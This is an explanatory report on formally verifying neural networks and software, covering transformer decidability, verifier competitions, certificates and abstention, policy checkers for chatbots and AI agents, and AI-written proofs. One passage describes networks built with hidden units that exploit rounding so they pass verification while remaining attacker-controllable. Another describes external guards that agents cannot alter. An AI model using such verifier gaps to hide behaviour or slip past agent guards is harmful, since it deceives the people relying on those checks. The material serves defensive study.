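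Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Softmax attention takes a weighted average over the positions, while unique hard attention, a simplified model, uses only the position with the highest score. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a transformer with unique hard attention accepts any input, or whether two such transformers accept the same inputs. The results also apply to transformers with a fixed number of bits.

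These problems are so hard because even the shortest input that a small transformer accepts can be far too long to write down. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of moderate size that can check whether an input lists the numbers from 0 to 2^(2^N) in order. For N = 10, the final number has 309 digits. Some recurrent networks have to be exponentially larger to do the same job, so the compactness of transformers makes them harder to verify.

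*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague et al., 2026) reports that verification is undecidable for transformers in general, and that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write out intermediate steps. The paper studies C-RASP, a small programming language for computations that transformers can do by counting symbols. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets are correctly nested by counting the opening and closing ones. Even the question of whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input is undecidable.

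Jiang and colleagues verified C-RASP programs from the research literature by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that existing checkers can analyse. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. A proof about a C-RASP program applies to a transformer only if both give the same output on every relevant input.

Any language model in use has a limited input length and finite precision, so questions about it are decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 fragments, which is far too many to check one by one.

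### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some claims about the difficulty of verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least c^n time for some constant c above 1. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. For every c above 1, such an algorithm takes less than c^n time once n is large enough.

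The hypothesis mattered for neural networks because of the translation described above. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v ReLU units, and an older result allows researchers to assume that c is roughly proportional to v. If 3-SAT needed exponential time, verifying a ReLU network would take time exponential in its number of units. The hypothesis no longer supports this lower bound or others that assumed it. They could still be true, but they would need a different proof.

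NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because it only means that problems can be translated into one another in polynomial time. It is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The undecidability results don't depend on the hypothesis either, because they ultimately rest on Turing's theorem. Nor does EXPSPACE-completeness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P equals NP.

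The new algorithm also does not automatically provide a faster verifier. Using it would require translating the network into a 3-SAT puzzle, which needs many true-or-false variables for each number. With 32 bits for each of 300 units, the puzzle would have at least 9,600 variables. If, for illustration, the algorithm took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, it would need about 2^726 steps, far more than the 2^300 combinations of ReLU cases.

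### What current tools can verify

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. For each question, a tool had to prove that a network had a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The table gives the results of the four highest-scoring tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

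| Tool | Questions solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92.1%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46.0%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits the problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. This suggests that most of the extra work in a modern verifier goes into the proofs. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

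The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, which concerned small changes to between one and all of the image's 150,528 input values. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 properties. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, although large language models can have a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network here. The share of questions solved also depends on which questions were chosen. The designers of several tests had removed the easy ones, so 93.8 per cent is not the chance of success with a new network.

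One of the oldest tests of neural network verification uses **ACAS Xu**, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks are compact substitutes for a large table of advisories. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One property to verify is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A later section covers a proof about the table of a related system, ACAS X.

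The test applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, for a total of 186 questions. In the original experiments, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. A counterexample proves that the network breaks the property for some input, but not that this would lead to a collision.

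Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. One classifier labelled 83.54 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.04 per cent of the test images, a verifier proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another network of the same design labelled 57.19 per cent correctly, and proofs for changes of up to 8 steps covered 35.49 per cent.

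### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. A wrong answer can be an invalid counterexample or a false claim that a property holds, which is worse for the user because a faulty network then passes verification. Agate had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, in a test that its own team had designed with hidden counterexamples to expose unsound verifiers.

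The true number of false claims may be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions. The organisers count a claim that a property holds as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports that a property holds if sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer says that such answers are unsound, yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct.

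The tool ACT claimed to have verified all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT may be exceptionally good at this task, but its rivals had little chance of refuting a false claim, because the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers hope to eventually require a proof with every claim that a property holds. One of the competition's tests, a set of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks, already has known answers. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

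### Proofs about real numbers and chips that round

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs. Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and require rounding after most operations. Consider the one-unit network

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, the output is x. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent any number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so for x between 0 and 1 the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. If an output above 0.5 means "urgent", a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that x = 0.9 is urgent, but the computer will never return "urgent" for any x in this range.

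Researchers have used such errors to attack verifiers. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to search for counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness results. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden units that exploit rounding, so that the networks pass verification even though an attacker can change their behaviour.

Bergsträßer and colleagues note that floating-point addition can give different results when the same numbers are added in a different order, so their results for fixed precision assume a fixed order. A proof about a network run with one program or chip may therefore not hold when the same network is run with another.

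Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that only approximately satisfied the conditions. One tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

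A verifier can instead model the rounding. PyRAT's developers say that its analysis is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. But exact modelling can take a lot of computation. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić showed in 2021 that bit-exact verification of networks that use low-precision whole-number arithmetic is PSPACE-hard. It takes less computation to prove the property with a margin, for example that the score for "urgent" exceeds the score for "routine" by at least 0.01. The property then also holds when the network runs on a computer, if rounding can't change the difference by that much. Engineers have to calculate the possible rounding error for each network, since in the one-unit example it can be as large as 1.

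## What should a system do when it can prove neither yes nor no?

A neural network verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown" instead of guessing. Decision systems can follow the same principle, answering yes or no only when they can supply evidence and otherwise abstaining. If the question is undecidable, a system that always stops and never answers without proof has to abstain in some cases.

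### Three answers instead of two

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that an AI system whose statements affect politics, law or health should be able to assert a claim, deny it or return "undetermined". The system may assert or deny a claim only if it attaches a certificate, meaning evidence that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected "A or not A" as a general law because he held that a mathematician may assert it only with a proof of A or a proof of not-A.

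A denial needs its own certificate, because failing to prove a claim doesn't refute it. Suppose the triage adviser must determine whether a patient's temperature is at least 39 degrees, using a thermometer accurate to within 0.3 degrees. A reading of 39.4 puts the temperature between 39.1 and 39.7, so the adviser can assert the claim. A reading of 38.5 puts it no higher than 38.8, so the adviser can deny the claim. A reading of 38.9 leaves a range from 38.6 to 39.2, so the answer is "undetermined" until somebody takes a better measurement. In general, if a value lies between l and u, the system asserts "at least τ" when l ≥ τ, denies it when u < τ, and otherwise abstains.

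Jülich's main example is a fictional cabinet secretary suspected of corruption over oil leases. One condition of the charge is that the secretary received a benefit worth at least $500,000. The first records put its value between $300,000 and $800,000, so the condition can be neither proved nor disproved. After a congressional committee obtains more documents, the range narrows to $760,000 to $840,000, and the condition holds. The charge also requires a favourable official act and a link between that act and the benefit.

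The system needs evidence for every condition to assert the charge. To deny it, the system must rule out every act and payment that could fit, so the charge may remain undetermined even if the secretary is innocent. Jülich therefore suggests that the system also assess specific allegations, each naming one act and one payment, because it can deny these by refuting a single condition.

The system must report why it abstained. Possible reasons include missing evidence, evidence that fails the agreed standard, bounds that are too wide, an exhausted computing budget, and valid certificates for both yes and no. More computing time may help if the budget ran out, but it won't supply missing evidence such as a bank record.

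### Why some abstention is unavoidable

Jülich proves a lemma about systems that never abstain. Take a yes-or-no question and a declared scope, meaning the set of cases that the system is supposed to handle. Suppose that the system

- stops with a yes or a no for every case in the scope, and
- attaches to every yes a certificate that proves the claim, and to every no a certificate that refutes it.

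The following procedure then decides the question:

1. Run the system on the given case. It stops with a yes or a no.
2. Search the record of the run for a certificate that supports the answer. The record is finite and a program can check each certificate, so the search ends, and by assumption it succeeds.
3. Return the answer with its certificate, which guarantees that the answer is correct.

If no algorithm decides the question on the declared scope, no system can have both properties. The proof is short because this follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Jülich considers the lemma important because of the design choices it forces. The lemma also covers time limits. A question may be decidable in principle but not within five seconds, so a system with a five-second limit must sometimes abstain.

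A system asked whether an equation has a whole-number solution can certify "yes" by giving one. For x² − 4y = 2, it can certify "no" by showing that x² would have to leave remainder 2 when divided by 4, while every square leaves 0 or 1. By Matiyasevich's theorem, no algorithm answers this question correctly for every equation, so a system that always stops and certifies its answers must abstain on infinitely many equations. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would give an algorithm that is correct for every equation.

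Designers who don't want their system to abstain can let it answer without certificates, treat every failure to prove "yes" as a "no", or remove the difficult cases from its scope. Jülich warns that a falling abstention rate can conceal the last of these. Of two systems with the same fall, one may have obtained records that settle open cases, while the other has merely excluded every case that depends on a congressional finding. (A theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan, which a later section covers, also concerns systems that may abstain.)

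### Answers that carry their own evidence

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y and a certificate w, often called a witness. A separate program, the checker, accepts y only if w proves that y is a correct answer for x.

Suppose a hospital wants to divide its staff into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled work together. If this is possible, the division is the certificate, and the checker confirms that each quarrel is between people on different shifts. If it is impossible, the certificate is an odd number of people in a ring, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ann. The shifts would have to alternate around the ring, which can't work with an odd number. A theorem of graph theory guarantees that one of the two certificates always exists. Either way, the checker only compares names with the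 list of quarrels, and it doesn't matter how the other program found the answer.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers adopted this approach around 1995 and rewrote all its algorithms to use it. A wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker missed it, and the developers considered the checkers simple enough to be obviously correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) presents a method for proving checkers correct and includes an example whose checker fits on one page.

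Checking one answer can be far easier than verifying the program that produced it. A proof about the program has to cover every input, while the checker handles one input and one certificate. The solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 took decades to find, but anyone can confirm it by cubing three numbers and adding the results. The program that searches for certificates can be a neural network that nobody understands, since the checker rejects its mistakes.

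Engineers who rely on a sound checker give up any guarantee of an answer. If a program produces only nonsense, the checker rejects everything and the user never gets a decision. Some correct answers may also have no short certificate, which can happen when a neural network does have the property being checked.

George Necula applied the same idea to programs from untrusted sources in his 1997 paper on **proof-carrying code**. It works in four steps:

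1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of the computer's memory a program may read.
2. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program's text what the proof has to establish, and checks the proof line by line.
4. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

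A digital signature would only identify the supplier, and even a trusted supplier makes mistakes. With a proof, the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer runs it only if the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the policy. The supplier has the harder job of finding the proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system in which the recipient has to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code. Even a small checker can have bugs, which the next section covers.

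Developers now use similar checks on each action an AI agent tries to take. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a procedure, proved correct in Lean, that determines whether a formal policy allows an agent's next tool call (a request to another program, for instance to send a payment). The guarantee depends on trusted information about the current state. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of Greenlight, a commercial service with a similar purpose. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks tool calls that violate approved policies, and it runs outside the agent's software so that the agent can't change the rules.

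### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

An older AWS service, Automated Reasoning checks, compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* illustrates the process with a question about parental leave:

1. Language models translate the policy into variables and logical rules. One rule might be "if an employee is full-time and has worked here for more than 12 months, the employee is eligible".
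2. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave, and the chatbot answers "yes". Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises ("full-time", "18 months") and a claim ("eligible").
3. A solver determines whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

The service has seven possible verdicts, and AWS recommends a response to each.

| Verdict | Meaning | Recommended response |
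|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the policy. | Send the answer. |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the premises and the policy. | Rewrite or block the answer. |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on something left open. | Add the missing condition or a caveat, or ask the user. |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the policy, or the policy contradicts itself. | Check the input, then the policy. |
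| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about what the text means. | Improve the descriptions of the variables, or ask the user. |
| Too complex | The text or the policy exceeds the service's limits. | Shorten the text or simplify the policy. |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable. | Add variables, or filter out irrelevant questions. |

In Jülich's terms, "valid" is an assertion, "invalid" is a denial, and the other findings are abstentions with a reason. The solver has to test for "impossible" first, because everything follows from a contradiction and the claim would otherwise be both valid and invalid. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service only reports its findings and blocks nothing, so the customer's own software has to act on them.

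*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how the service works and gives an example where it avoided an error that two language models made. A senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. With the 40 per cent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, the ticket costs $35.75. But visitors can also buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, although using them limits the discount to 25 per cent. The ticket then costs $38.125 before tax. The visitor can pay $15 of this with credits that cost $9, and the total with tax falls to about $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer. The solver found the cheaper combination and returned "satisfiable", because the answer depends on whether the visitor buys credits.

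### What the 99 per cent figure measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the launch of Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the 99% figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and Amazon's Byron Cook repeated it in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026). Neither announcement explains how AWS measured it. The figure is probably based on a 99.4 per cent result in An and colleagues' paper, though the paper doesn't mention AWS's advertised figure.

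The test used 563 pairs of questions and answers about 59 documents. The answer was correct in 377 pairs. The team produced most of the other answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and defined "soundness" as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Ten decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4 per cent.

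By this measure, a program that approved nothing would score 100 per cent, and one that approved everything would score 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the answers were correct. The measure also differs from soundness in the logical sense, which allows no wrong approvals. In 1,131 decisions about correct answers, the service confirmed the answer 169 times (14.9 per cent) and left it unconfirmed 962 times. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4 per cent. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

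| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| LINC, an earlier logic-based method | 75 | 1 |
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Amazon's service, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 |
| Amazon's service, single translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several model responses | 976 | 118 |

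The three judges made three times as many wrong approvals as the service, but they also confirmed more than twice as many correct answers, so their approvals were almost as reliable (92.4 per cent against 94.4). An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often one will lead to a wrong approval. They add that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or a person can take over.

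### Errors in translation

The solver's step is mathematically sound, but AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors because language models produce it. So the ten wrong approvals presumably arose when the models translated a policy or an answer. Requiring several models to agree reduces such errors, but they can all misread a sentence in the same way.

A translation can also leave something out. In an AWS example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but only a customer who checks that list will notice the omission.

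The main test used the language models' translations of the policies without human correction. In a smaller study, An and colleagues corrected the translation of Ryanair's refund policy by hand. One sentence in the policy rules out refunds for passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and a later section makes an exception for those denied boarding. The models had turned both into strict rules, so the service labelled a correct answer "impossible". Several hours of work on the policy raised the number of correct answers the service confirmed from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the study had only 62 test cases, and the team had kept only about a third of them out of the revision process.

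Some defects were in the original text. The airline's policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify, and a better translator can't settle that. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on contract review, also identifies vague policy language as the main obstacle. Adding more explicit rules to the original policy raised a language model's accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent.

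Researchers have begun to check the translation itself. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Agreement is evidence that the translation is faithful but doesn't prove it. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead analyzes the sentence to derive possible readings and certifies a translation only if it is equivalent to one of them. It can also return "abstain". The certificate still depends on the assumption that a person would accept each derived reading.

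### When no certificate arrives in time

Abstaining leaves open what to do next. Jülich describes a benefits office that has to decide a claim by a legal deadline while its system returns "undetermined". The office may refer the claim to a person, follow a legal presumption or apply a cautious default, and somebody has to choose one in advance.

A system that can prove neither yes nor no can still take a default action. This lets it act in every case without contradicting the lemma, because taking the action doesn't answer the question. The triage adviser can treat every undetermined patient as urgent, as long as the record shows that the urgency is unproven. Access systems such as Cedar do something similar when they refuse any request that no policy permits.

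Machines that move may not have time to wait for a person. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the **Simplex architecture** for such cases. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second. If the complex controller can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the car could cover 2.01 metres before the next check and reach 20.2 metres per second. It would then need just over 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the complex controller continue only if the obstacle is at least 42.82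 metres away. The proof covers braking and the switch, and the only fact it uses about the complex controller is its maximum acceleration. It assumes that the sensors, the brakes and the figures are right. The method also works only because stopping is safe here, and there may be no equally safe default for a patient who needs treatment.

### The cost of abstaining

An invented example shows the trade-off. One system certifies 820 of 1,000 cases and refers the other 180 to human reviewers. A rival system decides all 1,000 and gets 97 per cent right, but nobody knows which 30 it got wrong.

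If the certificates are sound and the specification is right, the first system makes no errors in its 820 cases, so the total number of errors depends on the reviewers. If they get 5 per cent of the referred cases wrong, there are 9 errors. If they hurry and get 20 per cent wrong, there are 36, more than the rival system makes. The two systems make the same number of errors when the reviewers get one referred case in six wrong. Translation errors would reduce the first system's advantage further, since mistakes in 1 per cent of the certified cases would add about eight errors.

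A system that abstains often can be useless, or can just pass the difficult cases to people who have too little time for them. At a referral rate of 18%, an airline that handles 100,000 booking changes a day would have to review 18,000 of them. AWS argues that requiring human approval for every action by an agent scales badly, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Jülich adds that the burden may be unequal, because groups with poor records may receive "undetermined" more often and face delays or extra scrutiny.

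Difficult cases exist whether or not a system can abstain, and requiring a yes or no hides them among the easy ones. Designers can also reduce abstention without weakening the checker, by gathering more evidence or searching longer for certificates. An and colleagues let a language model revise its answers using the solver's counterexamples. On company policies that people had corrected, the share of answers the service approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent in three rounds. On the uncorrected policies of the main test, it rose only from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent in ten rounds.

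Reviewers also work faster if the system tells them why it abstained, since they may then have to settle only one missing fact. Jülich wants institutions to guarantee timely review and to track abstention rates for different groups. None of this helps if there are too few reviewers, in which case the operator has to hire more, restrict the system to cases it can usually certify, or adopt a default and take responsibility for its consequences.

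## How much real software can be proved correct today, and what checks the proof checker?

Until recently, proving a real program correct took far more work than writing it. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all other programs may do. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, which checks proofs. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

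*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes another landmark, CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code. Its developers proved that the machine code behaves as the C program requires. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Rocq.

Few programs are critical enough to justify such costs, but AI models that write proofs are now lowering them. The startup Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translation is correct. This took about two person-days, and the company estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI. Textbook exercises are tidier than ordinary software, so AI may not save as much work on ordinary software.

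### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem announced a project on ordinary software in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of functions that other programs use, for example to unpack a compressed file or read an image. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a program passes data to a library.

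A proof needs a specification, and few libraries have one. Many do have fuzz tests, however. A fuzz test is a small program that takes any string of bytes and passes it to the library. Another program, the fuzzer, runs the test on millions of generated inputs and records any crash. The project worked in four steps:

1. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Where a fuzzer checks that the test program doesn't crash on the inputs it tries, the specification requires that it never crash on any input up to a certain size.
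2. A compiler translated the library and its test into machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors.
3. Claude wrote a proof that the machine code meets the specification.
4. Rocq checked the proof.

If Claude found a bug, it could repair the library and write a proof about the new version.

The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. In one decompression program, a counter could fall below its minimum, causing the program to write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Others included a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in the widely used XML reader libexpat, and a logical error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

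Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is careful about what the proofs guarantee, and the conditions exclude a good deal:

- **Single-threaded programs.** Many programs run several threads, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. Some of the hardest bugs occur when two threads change the same data, and the proofs don't cover these.
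- **RISC-V machine code.** Most computers and phones have Intel-compatible or ARM processors. The same library compiled for those is a different program, which needs its own proof.
- **Inputs up to a set size.** If the limit for the image decoder had been 10 megabytes, a proof could have succeeded despite the bug.
- **A modelled Linux.** The proofs rely on a formal description of how the Linux operating system responds when a program asks it, for instance, to open a file. They don't apply if the real system responds differently.

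The property is also narrow. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it would pass. This narrowness made the project possible, because "does not crash" means much the same for every library, and nobody had to write down what each one is supposed to compute.

### Success at proofs and success at specifications

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems for AI systems. For each problem, the system reads an English description, writes a formal specification in Lean, and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. Separately, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all the steps for one of the 161 problems.

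In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER test with three newer AI agents and longer time limits. The agents now completed every step for up to 59 problems. Most of their remaining failures were due to the benchmark, because 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

| Agent | Specifications judged valid (of 161) | Specifications proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | Programs proved correct against a sound reference (of 78) | Programs proved correct against the agent's own valid specification (of 157) |
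|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 70 | 151 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 72 | 142 |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 53 | 118 |

In the specification columns and the last column, the table counts a problem if the agent succeeded in at least one of two runs. The figures for programs proved correct are solid because Lean checked the proofs. The label "valid" is less certain, because it means that the agent itself compared its specification with the reference and judged its own version a reasonable reading of the English text. Sosso and colleagues inspected the work of Claude Code, the strongest agent, and found its judgements reliable.

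Most of the errors in the reference specifications were errors of logic that are easy to miss. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" where it should have had "if P, then Q". For the triage adviser, the intended rule might be "if the temperature is at least 39, the answer is 'urgent'". With "and", the specification would require every patient to have a temperature of at least 39, which no program can ensure. Such a mistake can easily go unnoticed in a benchmark because any two specifications that no program can meet are logically equivalent. An agent that also writes an impossible specification can therefore prove that it matches the reference.

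Other errors made the reference too weak, which a correct proof does not reveal. Claude Code proved programs correct against 34 flawed references, and its proof attempts exposed only about half of the flaws. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of them.

In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the English text also allowed a different reading, often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Claude Code tried to list all reasonable readings of the problems it had failed to match. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 of them were equivalent to the reference. The agents could prove most of what they were asked to prove, but neither they nor the people who wrote the benchmark could always tell from the English what the specification should be.

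These are single functions like those in programming exercises, so the results don't show how the agents would do on a large system.

### Thirty million lines of proof

Mathematics better shows how large a proof AI can now produce. In August 2026, Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, but it relies on centuries of earlier work and skips steps that an expert can fill in, whereas a proof in Lean must include every step. Anthropic says the Lean proof has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

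According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the formalization has about 10.5 million lines containing 29,511 theorems, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. People occasionally set priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also built on Mathlib and two earlier projects.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is larger still, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all its arguments. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

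To trust such a proof, a reader only needs to inspect the final statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms, not all 17 million lines. Suppose an intermediate theorem doesn't mean what the agent that wrote it intended. The kernel will reject any later step that depends on the intended meaning, and if no step does, the mistake is harmless.

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis roughly as follows: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a value by convention and then excludes that case.

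The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis only if ζ is defined correctly. If a file defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s, then ζ(s) = 0 would never occur, and the statement would be true but worthless. Alpöge's proof uses Mathlib's definition, which predates the proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sutherland, also tested whether the theorem can be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test would probably have failed if the definition were wrong.

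A proof checker will accept a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis if someone first adds the hypothesis as an axiom. So that readers can check for such assumptions, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, along with any "sorry", which marks a missing proof. Both large proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these state that two statements are equal if they imply each other, that an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection, and that items can be treated as equal after they are grouped by a given relation.

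This inspection is short for Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians have agreed on the statement for centuries. Software rarely has such an agreed statement. Cade Metz points out in The New York Times that software is much messier than mathematics and that somebody must first specify how an application should behave.

### What a proof relies on

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to work properly for the proof's conclusion to hold in practice. When the proof is about a program, the trusted base includes much more than the proof checker.

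| Part of the trusted base | Possible failure | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, definitions and axioms | The theorem isn't the one people wanted. | People read them, and a tool compares them with a trusted version. |
| Kernel of the proof assistant | It accepts an invalid proof. | Several independent kernels check the same proof. |
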